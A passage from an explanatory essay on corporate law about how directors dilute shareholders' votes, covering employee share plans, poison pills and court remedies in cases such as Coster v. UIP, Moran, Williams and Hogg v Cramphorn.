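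She also accepted that Polaroid faced a real threat, because its shareholders might sell too cheaply even after a full campaign. Polaroid had won a patent case against Kodak and was about to go to trial over damages, claiming some $5.7 billion. Shareholders could not easily judge what the claim was worth, and the company could not tell them its own estimate without helping Kodak. The Los Angeles Times' *Polaroid Wins Court Round* reported that the employee plan and the buyback, which Berger let go ahead, would together put about 30 per cent of the shares in friendly hands. Shamrock gave up after the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the buyback.

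#### NCR: a plan that came too late

NCR, a computer company based in Ohio, tried an employee plan two years later and lost. AT&T had made a hostile bid for it in December 1990 and was asking shareholders to remove the whole board, which required 80 per cent of all the votes. In February 1991, about a month before the meeting, NCR created a plan that held roughly 8 per cent of the votes.

If the plan's shares counted against AT&T, AT&T would need 80 of the other 92 votes in every hundred, or 87 per cent of them. NCR's directors said they wanted the plan to benefit employees. In *NCR v. AT&T* (1991), a federal court in Ohio applied the law of Maryland, where NCR was incorporated. It found that the plan's primary purpose was to defeat AT&T and held the plan invalid.

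NCR's stake for employees was smaller than Polaroid's, so size does not explain the different results. NCR acted during a bid and shortly before a vote that the new shares might decide. Polaroid acted after Shamrock had asked for a meeting but before it had made an offer or announced a proxy contest, and Polaroid could point to earlier work on the plan. Even so, Polaroid acted uncomfortably soon after a bidder appeared. Under the 2023 test, a judge who thought Shamrock's approach had already begun a contest for control would also have to ask whether Polaroid needed to issue so many shares.

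### Coster v. UIP

The UIP case involved a single employee, but his shares mattered more than Polaroid's 13.4 per cent because the other votes were tied. Steven Schwat, Cornelius Bruggen and Wout Coster founded the company in 2007 with a third of the shares each. Bruggen left in 2011 and gave back his shares without payment, which left Schwat and Coster with half each and no way to settle a disagreement.

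In 2013 Wout Coster told his colleagues that he had leukaemia. The next year the parties provisionally agreed that two executives, Peter Bonnell and Heath Wilkinson, would buy his half for $2,125,000, but they never completed the deal. Coster died in April 2015, and his widow, Marion, inherited the shares. She received no distributions from the company and became very worried about money. Years of talks about buying her out produced no agreement.

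In April 2018 she called a shareholders' meeting to elect new directors. Schwat, Bonnell and Stephen Cox, the chief financial officer, held three of the board's five seats, and the other two were vacant. At the meeting on 22 May, Schwat voted against all her proposals, so the votes tied and the proposals failed. The board abolished the two vacant seats later that day. A second meeting, on 4 June, also ended in a tie, and the three directors stayed in office.

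Marion Coster then asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian. The board responded by selling Bonnell half as many new shares as UIP already had, for $41,289.67. In the formula from the first section, v and m were both half of N, so her share of the vote became a third:

| Holder | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Marion Coster | 50% | 33.3% |
| Steven Schwat | 50% | 33.3% |
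| Peter Bonnell | – | 33.3% |

The sale ended the tie, and with it her grounds for requesting a custodian. She sued to have it cancelled.

#### Why a fair price was not enough

In 2020 the trial judge, McCormick, found that the sale met the entire fairness test and saw no need to apply another. On the first appeal in 2021, the Delaware Supreme Court left that finding in place but held that she should have tested the sale further.

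Marion Coster had also lost the power to block Schwat's candidates, which had given her some leverage in the buyout talks. A fair price did not restore that power, and McCormick herself had found that the directors "obviously desired" to take it away.

The Supreme Court therefore told her to review the sale under *Schnell* and *Blasius*. If the sale failed either test, she was to cancel it and decide whether UIP needed a custodian after all.

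#### Why the sale survived

McCormick upheld the sale again in 2022. She found that the board had wanted to weaken Coster's position, but also to keep and reward Bonnell and to avoid having a custodian appointed. The Supreme Court affirmed her decision in 2023 under its new test.

The danger came from Coster's request for a custodian with full authority over UIP's operations and management. A custodian with narrower powers could have broken the tie. Appointing one with full authority would have allowed many of UIP's customers, which were companies set up to own particular properties, to end their contracts. These companies accounted for more than 95 per cent of UIP's revenue, according to its own valuation papers. McCormick called this an existential crisis.

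Bonnell was a plausible person to receive shares because of the old promises to him, and McCormick considered him essential to the company's survival. The board had also rejected more aggressive ways to break the tie, such as giving Schwat options or letting him vote the shares of a new employee plan, much as Norlin's directors had tried to do. Instead, it gave the deciding vote to Bonnell, who had sometimes disagreed with Schwat.

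This last point persuaded the Supreme Court that the sale was not preclusive. Coster's half of the votes had let her stop Schwat from winning an election, but she could not win one herself. With a third, she could elect a whole board if Bonnell joined her. She had lost her veto but now had, on paper, the same chance of forming a majority as either of the other two.

#### The case against the decision

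That was a poor exchange for Coster if Bonnell was never likely to vote with her. Weinstein, Richter and Sternheim remark in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Board Action that Has a Disenfranchising Effect* that Bonnell and Schwat seemed more likely to side with each other than with Coster. Bonnell sat on the board she was trying to change, and that board had issued him his shares. If he always voted with Schwat, Coster could neither elect a director nor block one with a third of the shares. When she held half, Schwat at least had to bargain with her.

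The board also had an obvious milder option, which was to explain the contracts to the court and argue against a custodian, or ask for one with only enough power to break the tie. Coster argued that the board could have opposed the appointment, and the Supreme Court answered that the lawsuit itself had created the crisis. But by McCormick's own account, the appointment of a custodian with broad powers, rather than the lawsuit, would let customers leave. A judge who knew this could have refused to appoint one. The 2023 test permits only what is necessary to meet a threat, and it is hard to see why the board had to issue the shares before finding out what the judge would do.

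Treating the lawsuit as a threat is also troubling in principle. Schwat's votes had helped cause the deadlock, which kept him and his colleagues in office. Delaware law lets a shareholder facing such a deadlock ask for a custodian. If the directors may instead end the deadlock by choosing a new shareholder, they can remove the need for a neutral custodian.

The price is another problem, because the board's valuation assumed that the buyer would have no control, but Bonnell's shares would decide every vote on which Coster and Schwat disagreed. A buyer might have paid well above the shares' value as a claim on UIP's profits to get that deciding vote. Bonnell had also waited years for the shares, and Coster pointed out that there was no evidence he had threatened to leave if he did not get them.

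Part of the answer is that the Supreme Court was reviewing McCormick's findings and would overturn them only if they were clearly wrong. Coster claimed, for instance, that Schwat and Bonnell controlled most of the companies that could end the contracts. But the court had only excerpts of the contracts, and Bonnell had testified that outside investors with 80 or 90 per cent stakes made those decisions. McCormick acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree on many points. Her findings support the view that the directors wanted to save the company, but they explain much less about why a smaller step would have failed.

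Weinstein and colleagues knew of no earlier Delaware decision upholding an act that disenfranchised a shareholder in a contested board election. They thought a court might decide differently if the new holder were not an essential employee who had long been promised shares, if the shareholder had asked for a custodian with less power, or if the board had diluted a majority holder instead of one of two equal shareholders. The decision therefore gives little assurance to boards in different circumstances.

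### CBS: diluting the holder who already had control

In the cases so far, directors issued shares to keep someone from gaining power, but the directors of CBS, the American broadcaster, wanted to take power from a shareholder who already had it. National Amusements, the Redstone family's company, held about 80 per cent of the votes in CBS but only about 10 per cent of its shares, because most CBS shares carried no vote. It also controlled Viacom, another media company, and its leader, Shari Redstone, wanted CBS and Viacom to merge. A committee of CBS's independent directors opposed the merger and feared that she would replace the board to push it through.

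In May 2018 the directors proposed to give every shareholder a fraction of a new voting share for each share they held, voting or nonvoting. National Amusements would have received new shares too, but its voting power would have fallen to roughly a fifth of the total. Nobody's financial stake would have changed, and the directors would not have picked the new voters individually.

Some Delaware judges had suggested a board could go this far. In *Mendel v. Carroll* (1994), Allen supposed that directors might dilute a controlling shareholder if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed the shareholder was exploiting the minority or threatening to do so. *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2013) added that a loyal board has no general duty to protect a controlling holder's position, but it may not dilute that holder to entrench itself. Seitz quoted both cases in 2023.

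The CBS directors' argument is stronger than the one the Atlas directors made. The Atlas directors wanted to protect shareholders from their own choice, but minority shareholders at CBS could not protect themselves by voting, since one holder could outvote them all. But investors in CBS knew when they bought non-voting shares that someone else had control. If Redstone used that control to force through an unfair merger, they could sue, and a court could require her to prove that its terms were fair. The CBS directors were asking to remove her control before she had forced through any such merger.

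CBS asked the Court of Chancery to stop National Amusements from interfering until the board could vote on the plan. Bouchard, who then headed the court, refused. He thought CBS's claim was plausible, but he reasoned that a controlling shareholder is normally entitled to defend its control and that the court could deal with any abuse later. The board approved the share distribution anyway, on condition that a court allow it. The parties settled in September 2018 and CBS dropped the plan, so no judge decided whether it was lawful. CBS and Viacom merged the following year.

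### What helped and what hurt

None of the features below has been enough on its own. The UIP board won despite acting at a suspicious time, and Condec's opponents lost even though the court did not find that they wanted to save their jobs. The table omits the CBS plan because no court ruled on it.

| Feature | Helped the board | Hurt the board |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Polaroid adopted its employee plan before Shamrock made an offer | Norlin acted within days of losing in court; NCR acted about a month before a vote |
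| Prior promise or plan | UIP had promised Bonnell shares several times | Norlin created its employee plan on the day it issued the shares |
| Payment | Polaroid's employees took a pay cut; Corporate Partners agreed to pay $300 million | Lunkenheimer raised no money; Norlin's plan gave a promissory note |
| Freedom to vote | Polaroid's employees directed their own shares; Bonnell could vote against Schwat | Norlin's directors voted the employees' shares |
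| Remaining path to victory | Shamrock could appeal to the uncommitted 57 per cent; Coster could win with Bonnell's support | Condec lost its majority; Norlin's challengers needed about 98 per cent of the votes the directors did not control |

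## Poison pills

The directors of Norlin, Polaroid and UIP defended themselves by issuing shares. A board with a poison pill, which lawyers call a rights plan, usually only has to threaten to sell cheap new shares to every shareholder except a bidder, because the bidder stops buying before the threat takes effect. Directors can adopt a pill without asking shareholders.

### How a pill works

A modern pill works in four steps:

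1. The company gives shareholders one right for each share they own. The right has almost no value at first.
2. The plan sets a trigger, a percentage of the shares that nobody may reach without the board's approval. Morrison Foerster's *2020 Poison Pill Recap and Current Trends*, a law firm's survey, gives 10 or 15 per cent as typical.
3. If a bidder reaches the trigger, its own rights become void. Every other shareholder may use each right to buy new shares from the company at half the market price.
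4. Until then, the directors can cancel all the rights for a token payment. They would do this if they agreed to sell the company to the bidder.

Under many pills, the board cannot stop the dilution once a bidder has crossed the trigger (Morrison Foerster, 2020). Other pills give the board a "last look", typically ten business days in which it can still cancel the dilution. A bidder therefore has a strong reason to reach an agreement with the board before crossing the trigger. According to *Defusing the Nuclear Weapon of Corporate Governance* (2022), a law review article, the threat of dilution makes a hostile bidder negotiate.

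### What the bidder loses

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares worth $10 each, and a bidder holds 150 of them, just enough to trigger a pill with a 15 per cent threshold. Each of the other 850 shares carries a right to buy two new shares for $10 in total. If their owners use every right, the company issues 1,700 shares and receives $8,500. It then has 2,700 shares and is worth $18,500, or about $6.85 a share.

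| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder's shares | 150 of 1,000 | 150 of 2,700 |
| Bidder's share of the vote | 15% | 5.6% |
| Value of the bidder's holding | $1,500 | $1,028 |
| Value of the others' holdings | $8,500 | $17,472 |
| Others' holdings, less the $8,500 they paid | – | $8,972 |

The bidder has lost $472, and the other shareholders have gained $472. Unlike a share issue at a fair price, the pill reduces the value of the bidder's holding as well as its voting power, because the company sells the new shares for less than they are worth and excludes the bidder from the sale.

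If the bidder holds a fraction f of the shares when it triggers this pill, its share of the vote falls to f/(3 − 2f), and it loses (1 − f)/(3 − 2f) of the value of its holding. That loss is between 31 and 33 per cent for any trigger between 5 and 20 per cent. A lower trigger therefore makes a bidder stop sooner but hardly changes the penalty for crossing it.

The board may also be able to exchange the rights for shares at no charge. If the owners of the other 850 shares received one free share for each share they held, the company would have 1,850 shares and still be worth $10,000. The bidder would keep more of its vote, 8.1 per cent, but its holding would be worth only $811. An exchange is also simpler, since nobody has to find cash.

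### Why Moran allowed it

In August 1984 the board of Household International, a finance, transport and retailing group, voted fourteen to two to adopt an early poison pill. Management had worried about a hostile bid for months, though nobody had made one. John Moran, a Household director, also chaired its largest shareholder, which had discussed buying the company with borrowed money. He sued to have the pill set aside and lost in the Delaware Supreme Court in *Moran v. Household Intern., Inc* (1985).

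The rights under Household's pill took effect when someone acquired 20 per cent of its shares or announced an offer for 30 per cent. If the bidder later merged with Household, each right would let its owner buy $200 worth of the bidder's shares for $100. A bidder could avoid this by taking control without merging, so companies later added the half-price sale of their own shares to their pills.

Moran objected that the pill would stop shareholders from receiving takeover offers and would hinder proxy contests. The court answered that the directors could cancel the rights, and that if a real bid came, they would have to justify any refusal under *Unocal*. A bidder could also stay just below 20 per cent, ask the other shareholders to replace the board, and have the new directors cancel the pill. The court had evidence that challengers with smaller stakes had often won proxy contests.

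Delaware law lets directors use a pill to come between shareholders and someone who wants to buy their shares, but only if shareholders can still replace those directors. McCormick (2021), in *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation*, explains that the court in *Moran* treated the interference with voting as nominal where a pill has a fairly high trigger and exempts people who merely collect revocable proxies.

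The argument has a practical weakness. Under *Moran*, a takeover bidder that wants to buy shares must first win an election, which costs money and takes time. If the company has a staggered board, the bidder may have to win two elections.

### Pills that a new board could not cancel

Under *Moran*, shareholders could still defeat a pill by electing directors who would cancel it. Some boards tried to prevent this. In 1997 Toll Brothers, an American housebuilder, adopted a "dead hand" pill, which only the directors then in office, or successors they approved, could cancel. Shareholders could still elect a bidder's candidates, but those directors would be unable to cancel the pill.

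In *Carmody v. Toll Brothers* (1998), Jacobs, a Court of Chancery judge, refused to dismiss a shareholder's challenge to a pill that only the existing directors could cancel. Delaware's statute lets a company give some directors more power than others only if its charter provides for it, and Toll Brothers' charter did not. Jacobs also thought the pill could coerce voters. Shareholders who wanted to accept an offer would have a reason to re-elect the existing directors even if they preferred the challengers, because the challengers could not cancel the pill.

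Quickturn, which made equipment for testing chip designs, tried a milder version the same year. Mentor Graphics had made a hostile bid and was campaigning to replace Quickturn's board. The directors responded with a rule that barred a newly elected board from canceling the pill for six months if doing so would help a buyer that had supported its election. The rule bound every member of the new board equally.

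The Delaware Supreme Court struck it down anyway in *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro* (1998). The statute gives a board full authority to manage the company unless the charter limits it, and whether to sell the company is one of the most important decisions a board makes, so one board could not take that decision away from the next, even for six months. The court did not need to decide whether the directors were selfish or whether six months was a reasonable delay.

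### When a challenger must stay small

A pill can affect who wins an election even when a challenger could still win. A challenger that must stop buying shares at 20 per cent has fewer votes than it might otherwise have bought, while the company's managers may already hold more than 20 per cent.

*Yucaipa v. Riggio* (2010) concerned a poison pill at the bookseller Barnes & Noble. As McCormick recounts, Ron Burkle's fund Yucaipa had acquired 17.8 per cent of the company and disclosed that it might buy as much as 50 per cent. Another fund, which had a history of copying Yucaipa's investments, raised its stake from 6.37 to 17.44 per cent. The board adopted a pill with a 20 per cent trigger but exempted the founder's existing stake of roughly 30 per cent.

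The exemption made it harder for a challenger to win a vote. If 90 per cent of the shares vote, a majority requires just over 45 per cent of all shares. A challenger with 19.9 per cent, facing a founder with 30 per cent, must win about 63 per cent of the remaining votes. If the pill had let the challenger match the founder's stake, it would have needed just over half of them.

Strine upheld the pill. The two funds together held more than 35 per cent, so the board had reason to fear a "creeping" acquisition, in which investors gain control through ordinary purchases without paying other shareholders extra for it. He also thought Yucaipa had a fair chance of winning a proxy contest. The other fund could still vote for Burkle's candidates, as long as the two did not form a group. Burkle lost the contest that autumn.

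#### Selectica: a pill that someone triggered

*Versata v. Selectica* (2010) concerned a much lower trigger. Selectica, a small software company, had never made an annual profit, but it could use its past losses to reduce tax on future profits. US tax law restricts this benefit if shareholders with 5 per cent or more increase their combined stake by over 50 percentage points within three years. To protect the benefit, the board lowered its existing pill's trigger from 15 per cent to 4.99 per cent in November 2008.

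Trilogy, the parent of Selectica's competitor Versata, then deliberately bought past the trigger and reached 6.7 per cent. Selectica's directors asked it to stop buying while they talked, but the two sides could not agree. The board then exchanged the rights, giving every other shareholder one new share for each share held, which roughly halved Trilogy's percentage. The directors also adopted a new pill in case Trilogy tried again.

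Trilogy argued that with a trigger below 5 per cent and a staggered board, nobody could realistically take control of Selectica. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted evidence that challengers with very small stakes had won contests at other small companies, and therefore held that the pill was not preclusive. The court considered that having to win two elections would slow a challenger down but would not make taking control impossible.

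The board's tax reason explained the pill's low trigger. A company without valuable tax losses would find it much harder to justify a trigger of 4.99 per cent. The pill still faced enhanced scrutiny, because any pill can entrench directors, whatever its purpose.

### Airgas: refusing an offer shareholders might want

Air Products, an industrial gas company, spent about a year trying to buy its competitor Airgas. By December 2010 it was offering $70 a share in cash and called this its final price. Airgas had a pill and a staggered board. In September its shareholders had elected all three of Air Products' candidates, but they were still a minority on the board. The new directors examined the offer and agreed with their colleagues that $70 was too low.

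In *Air Products v. Airgas* (2011), Chandler, who then headed the Court of Chancery, let the board keep its pill. He thought shareholders had all the information they needed, and he would personally have let them decide whether to sell. But he considered himself bound by Delaware Supreme Court decisions that treat an inadequate price as a threat. Many short-term investors had bought Airgas shares because of the bid and would probably accept $70 a share even if the company was worth more in the long run.

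Chandler's Airgas ruling seems to conflict with Allen's rule that directors may not override shareholders because they know better, but Allen was protecting a vote for directors, and Chandler was ruling on an offer for shares. A Delaware board may stop shareholders from accepting a price it considers too low, but it may not stop them from voting because it thinks they would choose the wrong directors. This distinction works only if a bidder can turn a dispute over price into an election, so a staggered board weakens it. Airgas had a staggered board, and its shareholders still could not sell after voting for the bidder's candidates once.

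Air Liquide bought Airgas in 2016 for $143 a share, more than twice Air Products' last offer. That price supports the directors' view that the offer was too low, but it does not show whether they or the shareholders should have decided. Had the shareholders sold in 2011, they could have invested the money elsewhere for those five years. A board that is wrong about the price can also keep its pill that long.

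### Pills against activists

An activist investor usually buys a minority stake and presses the board for changes, such as a new strategy or a new chief executive. It may start a proxy contest without wanting to buy the company. Pills protect shareholders from takeovers, so when a board uses one to limit the stake of an activist who isn't attempting a takeover, a court has to look more carefully at the board's reasons.

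#### Third Point: a lower trigger for activists

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Third Point LLC v. Ruprecht* (2014) concerned the auction house Sotheby's and a hedge fund run by Dan Loeb. Sotheby's pill let investors who filed the federal form for passive shareholders hold up to 20 per cent, while those who filed the form for investors with plans for the company had to stay below 10 per cent. Loeb held just under 10 per cent and was seeking three of the twelve board seats. The board refused his request to buy more shares.

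The court declined to stop the annual meeting. When the board adopted the pill, several hedge funds were buying the company's shares at once, so the board could reasonably fear that they would gain control together. This fear had faded by the time Loeb asked for his exemption. But the court accepted that Loeb, as the largest shareholder, might gain enough influence to block decisions without winning a majority. McCormick notes that the court relied partly on Loeb's aggressive conduct and warned boards not to treat such influence as a general excuse for defensive measures.

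Loeb could still win his three seats with 10 per cent of the shares, because the directors held very few. Sotheby's settled days after the ruling and gave him the seats. Dissenting shareholders could still win the vote under the pill, but which of the two triggers applied to a shareholder depended on whether they wanted to change the company, which is uncomfortably close to penalising dissent.

#### Williams: a year without activists

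Williams, whose pipelines and plants handle about 30 per cent of America's natural gas, lost more than half its market value in early 2020 as the pandemic and an oil price war hit energy companies. Charles Cogut, a director and retired takeover lawyer, proposed a pill that would keep activists away for a year. He told the court he regarded pills as "the nuclear weapon of corporate governance". The board adopted his plan on 19 March 2020, after two meetings on consecutive evenings. Most directors admitted they had not read its key provisions before shareholders sued.

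The pill's trigger was 5 per cent. Morgan Stanley, the company's bank, had told the directors that only 2 per cent of pills had triggers below 10 per cent. But McCormick did not consider the low trigger the pill's worst feature. Williams was so large that an investor could spend about $650 million on its shares before reaching 5 per cent, more than most pills with higher triggers allowed.

She was more concerned about a clause on investors acting in parallel. Federal disclosure rules combine two investors' holdings only if they have agreed to act together. Williams could combine them without an agreement if:

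- they knowingly acted in parallel, or towards a common goal, in connection with changing or influencing control of the company;
- each knew what the other was doing and took it into account;
- the board found at least one further sign of coordination, which could be as ordinary as exchanging information or attending meetings.

A "daisy chain" provision extended this to shareholders who did not know each other. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each own 2 per cent. If Ben acts in parallel with Ann and separately with Carla, the board could count their combined 6 per cent as one holding, even if Ann and Carla had never heard of each other. The company's own directors and officers were exempt when acting in those roles.

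The clause in Williams's pill did not apply to a public campaign for proxies. But a proxy contest is expensive, and losing one can damage the challenger's reputation, so shareholders usually ask a few others privately whether they would support one. Those conversations could fall under the clause, so shareholders could still contest an election but could not safely find out beforehand whether it was worth doing.

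#### Why the Williams pill failed

The directors gave three reasons for the pill. They wanted to prevent activism in general while markets were unsettled, to prevent activists from distracting managers or pursuing short-term profits, and to stop investors from secretly building large stakes. They knew of no activist who was doing any of these things.

McCormick rejected the first reason because activists have influence mainly through their ability to replace directors. Treating all activism as a threat amounts to claiming that shareholders should not try to change how directors run the company, which is an extreme form of the "we know better" argument. She rejected the second reason because the danger was hypothetical, and left open whether a board could ever treat a specific activist's short-term plans as a threat.

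McCormick took the third more seriously. Investors then had ten days after passing 5 per cent to disclose their holdings, and could keep buying in the meantime. (The federal regulator has since shortened the deadline to five business days.) In 2010 two investors acquired more than a quarter of the retailer J.C. Penney before they had to report. McCormick assumed, without deciding, that a board could use a pill to prevent such undisclosed buying.

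The Williams pill went much further than its purpose required. Legal scholars had proposed pills that would penalise only undisclosed stakes. Guhan Subramanian, who testified for Williams, had suggested a 5 per cent trigger with an exemption for anyone who disclosed within two days. Under the Williams pill, an activist who disclosed immediately still had to stay below 5 per cent.

The directors also argued that they would never trigger the pill over an innocent conversation. McCormick replied that shareholders had to act on what the board could do, because they could not rely on its restraint. In our example, a shareholder who triggers a pill at 5 per cent loses about a third of the holding's value. Few would risk that to find out how the board interprets "in parallel". Kahan and Rock (2019), in *Anti-Activist Poison Pills*, had objected to similar clauses for the same reason, and because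 shareholders should be able to discuss how to vote.

McCormick ordered Williams to stop operating the pill, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed her decision in November 2021. BLB&G (2021), a law firm for the winning side, called this a victory for all shareholders and said the court had confirmed that general worries about activism cannot justify a pill. Zeberkiewicz (2021), in *The Delaware Court of Chancery Enjoins “Extreme, Unprecedented” Stockholder Rights Plan*, saw no major shift in the law. His reading fits the judgment well, since McCormick objected to an unusual combination of terms and left room for a narrower pill against a particular investor.

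### How many companies have a pill

Few companies now keep a pill in force all the time. Morgan Stanley told the Williams board that the number of active pills had fallen from 946 at the end of 2009 to 55 at the end of 2019. *The Resurgent Rights Plan* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009) already described a growing number of successful shareholder proposals to cancel pills. Firms that advise large investors on voting had also begun to oppose directors who adopted or renewed a pill without putting it to a shareholder vote within a year.

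In April 2020, the largest proxy advisory firm recommended voting against Williams's chairman because of the pill. He kept his seat with 67 per cent of the vote, a low figure for a candidate with no opponent.

But the number of active pills is a poor guide to how many companies could use one, because many boards keep a draft ready, as Williams did, and can adopt it within a day or two. Twenty-one companies adopted pills between 13 March and 6 April 2020, and thirteen of them already faced an activist campaign. Boards still use pills this way, as Empery's did against ATG in February 2026.

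### Do pills raise prices or protect managers?

Supporters argue that a pill helps shareholders bargain. Thousands of scattered shareholders cannot negotiate with a bidder, but a board that can block the purchase can hold out for a higher price. Critics reply that managers can use the same power to refuse a good offer in order to keep their jobs. Researchers have tried to measure which effect is larger.

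Michael Ryngaert examined about 380 pills that companies adopted between 1982 and 1986. When a company announced a pill, its share price fell by less than 0.5 per cent on average, and by more than 1 per cent where investors already expected a takeover. This suggests investors thought pills would protect managers. But investors also learn from a pill that the board expects a bid, which should raise the price, so the price change reflects both effects.

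Robert Comment and William Schwert reached a more favourable conclusion in 1995, using data on companies listed on American stock exchanges from 1975 to 1991. Pills did not systematically deter takeovers, and companies with pills received higher bids. The pills may have raised bids by strengthening the board's position. But boards choose whether to adopt pills, and companies that have them may differ in other ways that affect what a bidder will pay.

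A pill seems to protect managers most when combined with a staggered board. Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied 92 hostile bids between 1996 and 2000, when almost any target could adopt a pill. In 2002 they reported that an effective staggered board raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 per cent. They found no increase in takeover prices large enough to make up for the lost takeovers, and estimated that the targets' shareholders were 8 to 10 per cent worse off. The sample is small, and companies with staggered boards may differ from others, but the study directly tests the practical weakness in *Moran* and found that more bidders gave up when the board took longer to replace.

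Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell found in 2009 that the more of six anti-takeover provisions, including a poison pill, a large American company had between 1990 and 2003, the lower its market value tended to be relative to its assets. In 2019, Emiliano Catan disputed the role of pills. He found that companies tended to adopt them after their value had already fallen, and that adopting or dropping one when no takeover was threatened made little difference to that value.

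Catan's result does not show that pills are harmless, because a company that drops its pill can adopt another overnight. A bidder therefore faces much the same obstacle whether or not the company has a pill, and comparing companies with and without pills will miss most of the effect. To measure that effect, researchers would need similar companies that could not adopt a pill, and very few exist under American law.

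## Remedies, and fixed rules that avoid asking about purpose

McCormick only had to order the company to stop operating the Williams pill, because nobody had triggered it. A court has more to undo once a board has issued shares, because somebody owns them and may have paid for them.

### What a court can order

If the board has moved a meeting or removed a seat, the court can reverse the change, provided the shareholder sues in time. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the meeting date in *Schnell*, but one judge thought the challengers had waited too long, in a brief dissent reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Problem of Incumbent Control*. Restoring a seat does little good after nominations have closed, so David reopened them for ten days in the Ionic case. Weinstein and colleagues explain that she would not normally have let the challengers replace a defective notice, but she did so because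 the board's misconduct had made the new nomination period necessary and the challengers had not intentionally concealed anything.

A court can cancel new shares or bar their holder from voting them. Cancellation restores every other holder's earlier fraction of the vote. It suits a recipient who took part in the board's plan, as Condec's rival did, and who can get its payment back. Barring the votes, as the court did in *Norlin*, lets the holder keep its financial interest, so it is better when the shares belong to employees who did nothing wrong. It is also better when a meeting is due before the court can hold a full trial, because the holders can have their votes back if the board later wins.

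#### When the new holder is innocent

An issue of shares for an improper purpose is voidable, so it stands until someone successfully challenges it, whereas a void act never has any legal effect. The difference matters to later buyers of the shares. In *Tianrui (International) Holding Company Ltd v China Shanshui Cement Group Ltd* (2024), Lords Hodge and Briggs explained for the Privy Council that a challenge may fail against a buyer who acted in good faith and did not know of the impropriety.

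A friendly holder who knows why the board chose him cannot use this defence. Someone who received shares as a gift usually cannot either, because the rule protects purchasers. But if the friendly holder resells on a stock exchange, the new owners will probably be innocent, and it may be impossible to tell which shares they bought. The diluted shareholder may then be left with a claim for money against the directors, which does not restore the vote. Seeking an injunction before the board issues the shares is much safer.

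The Delaware Code's *Subchapter VI. Stock Transfers* (2025) has separate procedures for ratifying defective shares and for asking a court whether they are valid. These mainly help companies that missed a required step, for instance by issuing more shares than the charter allowed. They do not excuse directors who followed every step for a bad purpose.

### Hogg v Cramphorn

English judges can also let the shareholders decide. This option comes from *Hogg v. Cramphorn Ltd. and Others* (Buckley, 1963), a dispute over a family-dominated company of corn and seed merchants with 60 shops in East Anglia and south-east England. Buckley heard the case in October 1963, but it is usually dated 1967, when the official law report appeared.

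In *Hogg v Cramphorn Ltd* (Chancery Division, 1966), a Mr Baxter, who had no experience of the trade, offered in March 1963 to buy all the company's shares. The directors, their relatives and their friends held about 37,000 of the 126,181 votes, so they could not be sure of stopping him. On 18 April the directors set up a trust for the company's employees. Its three trustees were the chairman, an employee and a partner in the company's audit firm. The board issued the trust 5,707 preference shares at £1 each, with ten votes per share, and the company gave the trust an interest-free loan to pay for them. On the same day the board told Baxter that it would not put his offer to the shareholders.

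The extra votes were essential to the plan:

| | Before the issue | If each new share had one vote | If each new share had ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors, relatives and friends | 29.3% | 28.1% | 20.2% |
| Employee trust | – | 4.3% | 31.1% |
| Directors' side in total | 29.3% | 32.4% | 51.3% |
| Other shareholders | 70.7% | 67.6% | 48.7% |

In May the board agreed to lend the trust another £28,293 to buy existing preference shares at £1.25 each, enough for about 22,600 more.

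Samuel Hogg, who became the registered owner of 50 shares three weeks after the issue, sued on behalf of nearly all the other shareholders. Buckley first held that the new shares could not have ten votes each, because the company's articles gave every share one vote. That ruling alone left the directors' side with well below half the votes, but he still had to decide whether the board could issue the shares at all.

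Buckley accepted that the directors had acted honestly and had thought Baxter's bid would harm the company, but he held that this was no defence. As the summary *Hogg v Cramphorn Limited* points out, a company's current managers are commonly convinced that it needs them. If a court let directors secure extra votes whenever they sincerely feared the majority's choice, it would have to judge whose policy was better. Buckley refused to do that for either side unless the majority was oppressing the minority.

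#### A meeting without the new votes

Buckley postponed his final order, rather than cancelling the shares, so that the company could hold a general meeting. The wrong was taking a decision away from the majority, and he reasoned that the majority's approval would remove the complaint. The trustees promised not to vote the new shares at the meeting. The shareholders approved the issue, and the trust kept its shares with one vote each.

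The promise was necessary because the new votes could otherwise have approved themselves. Suppose that the directors' side has d votes out of N and the board issues m new votes to friendly holders. Together they have a majority whenever

m > N − 2d.

At Cramphorn that threshold was about 52,200 votes, and the trust's shares were supposed to carry 57,070. If the recipients of new shares could vote on whether they should be admitted, a board could cure an improper issue by making it large enough to win the vote. Therefore, only the electorate as it stood before the issue can decide whether the board was entitled to add voters.

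The directors and their allies could still vote their original 37,000 shares at the meeting, so it was not entirely neutral. Even at full turnout, they needed only about 29 per cent of the other shareholders' votes to win.

Buckley's solution also surprised some lawyers. *Going the Whole Hogg v. Cramphorn?*, a 1968 note, describes an earlier belief that shareholders could not ratify an act that directors had done honestly but for the wrong purpose. In *Bamford v Bamford* (1970), the Court of Appeal nevertheless approved Buckley's decision. Shareholders in that case had ratified another share issue meant to block a bid, again without the new shares voting. *Ratification of the Directors’ Acts* (1978) finds a clear conflict between *Bamford* and the High Court of Australia's approach.

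### When shareholders' approval does not count

The difficulty with ratification is that a majority may approve a share issue because it harms the minority. One example is *Tianrui*, which concerned China Shanshui Cement, a Cayman Islands company. Tianrui, a competitor, held 28.16 per cent of the shares and could block major changes, which needed 75 per cent of the votes. In 2018 the company issued bonds and converted them into shares, which reduced Tianrui's holding to 21.85 per cent and ended its veto.

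The company said it issued the new shares because the Hong Kong stock exchange had threatened to delist it unless the public held at least a quarter of its shares. The issue met that requirement. Tianrui alleged that two other large shareholders had secretly arranged for the bonds to go to their associates. A majority had approved the issue at a general meeting on the day the company created the new shares.

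The Privy Council had to assume that Tianrui's allegations were true, because the company was trying to have the case dismissed before trial. On that assumption, Hodge and Briggs thought the approval plainly worthless, because a majority that joins in a plan to oppress a minority cannot ratify the plan by voting for it again. Excluding the new shares from the vote would not have helped Tianrui, since its opponents already had enough votes without them.

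The judgment also established that a diluted shareholder can sue. The Cayman courts had held that only the company could, because directors owe their duties to the company. But a company loses little when influence passes from one owner to another. The judges reasoned that a company's constitution is a contract with its shareholders and contains an implied promise that directors will issue shares only for proper purposes. Any shareholder can enforce that promise, however small their holding.

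#### Lacos Land: a vote under threat

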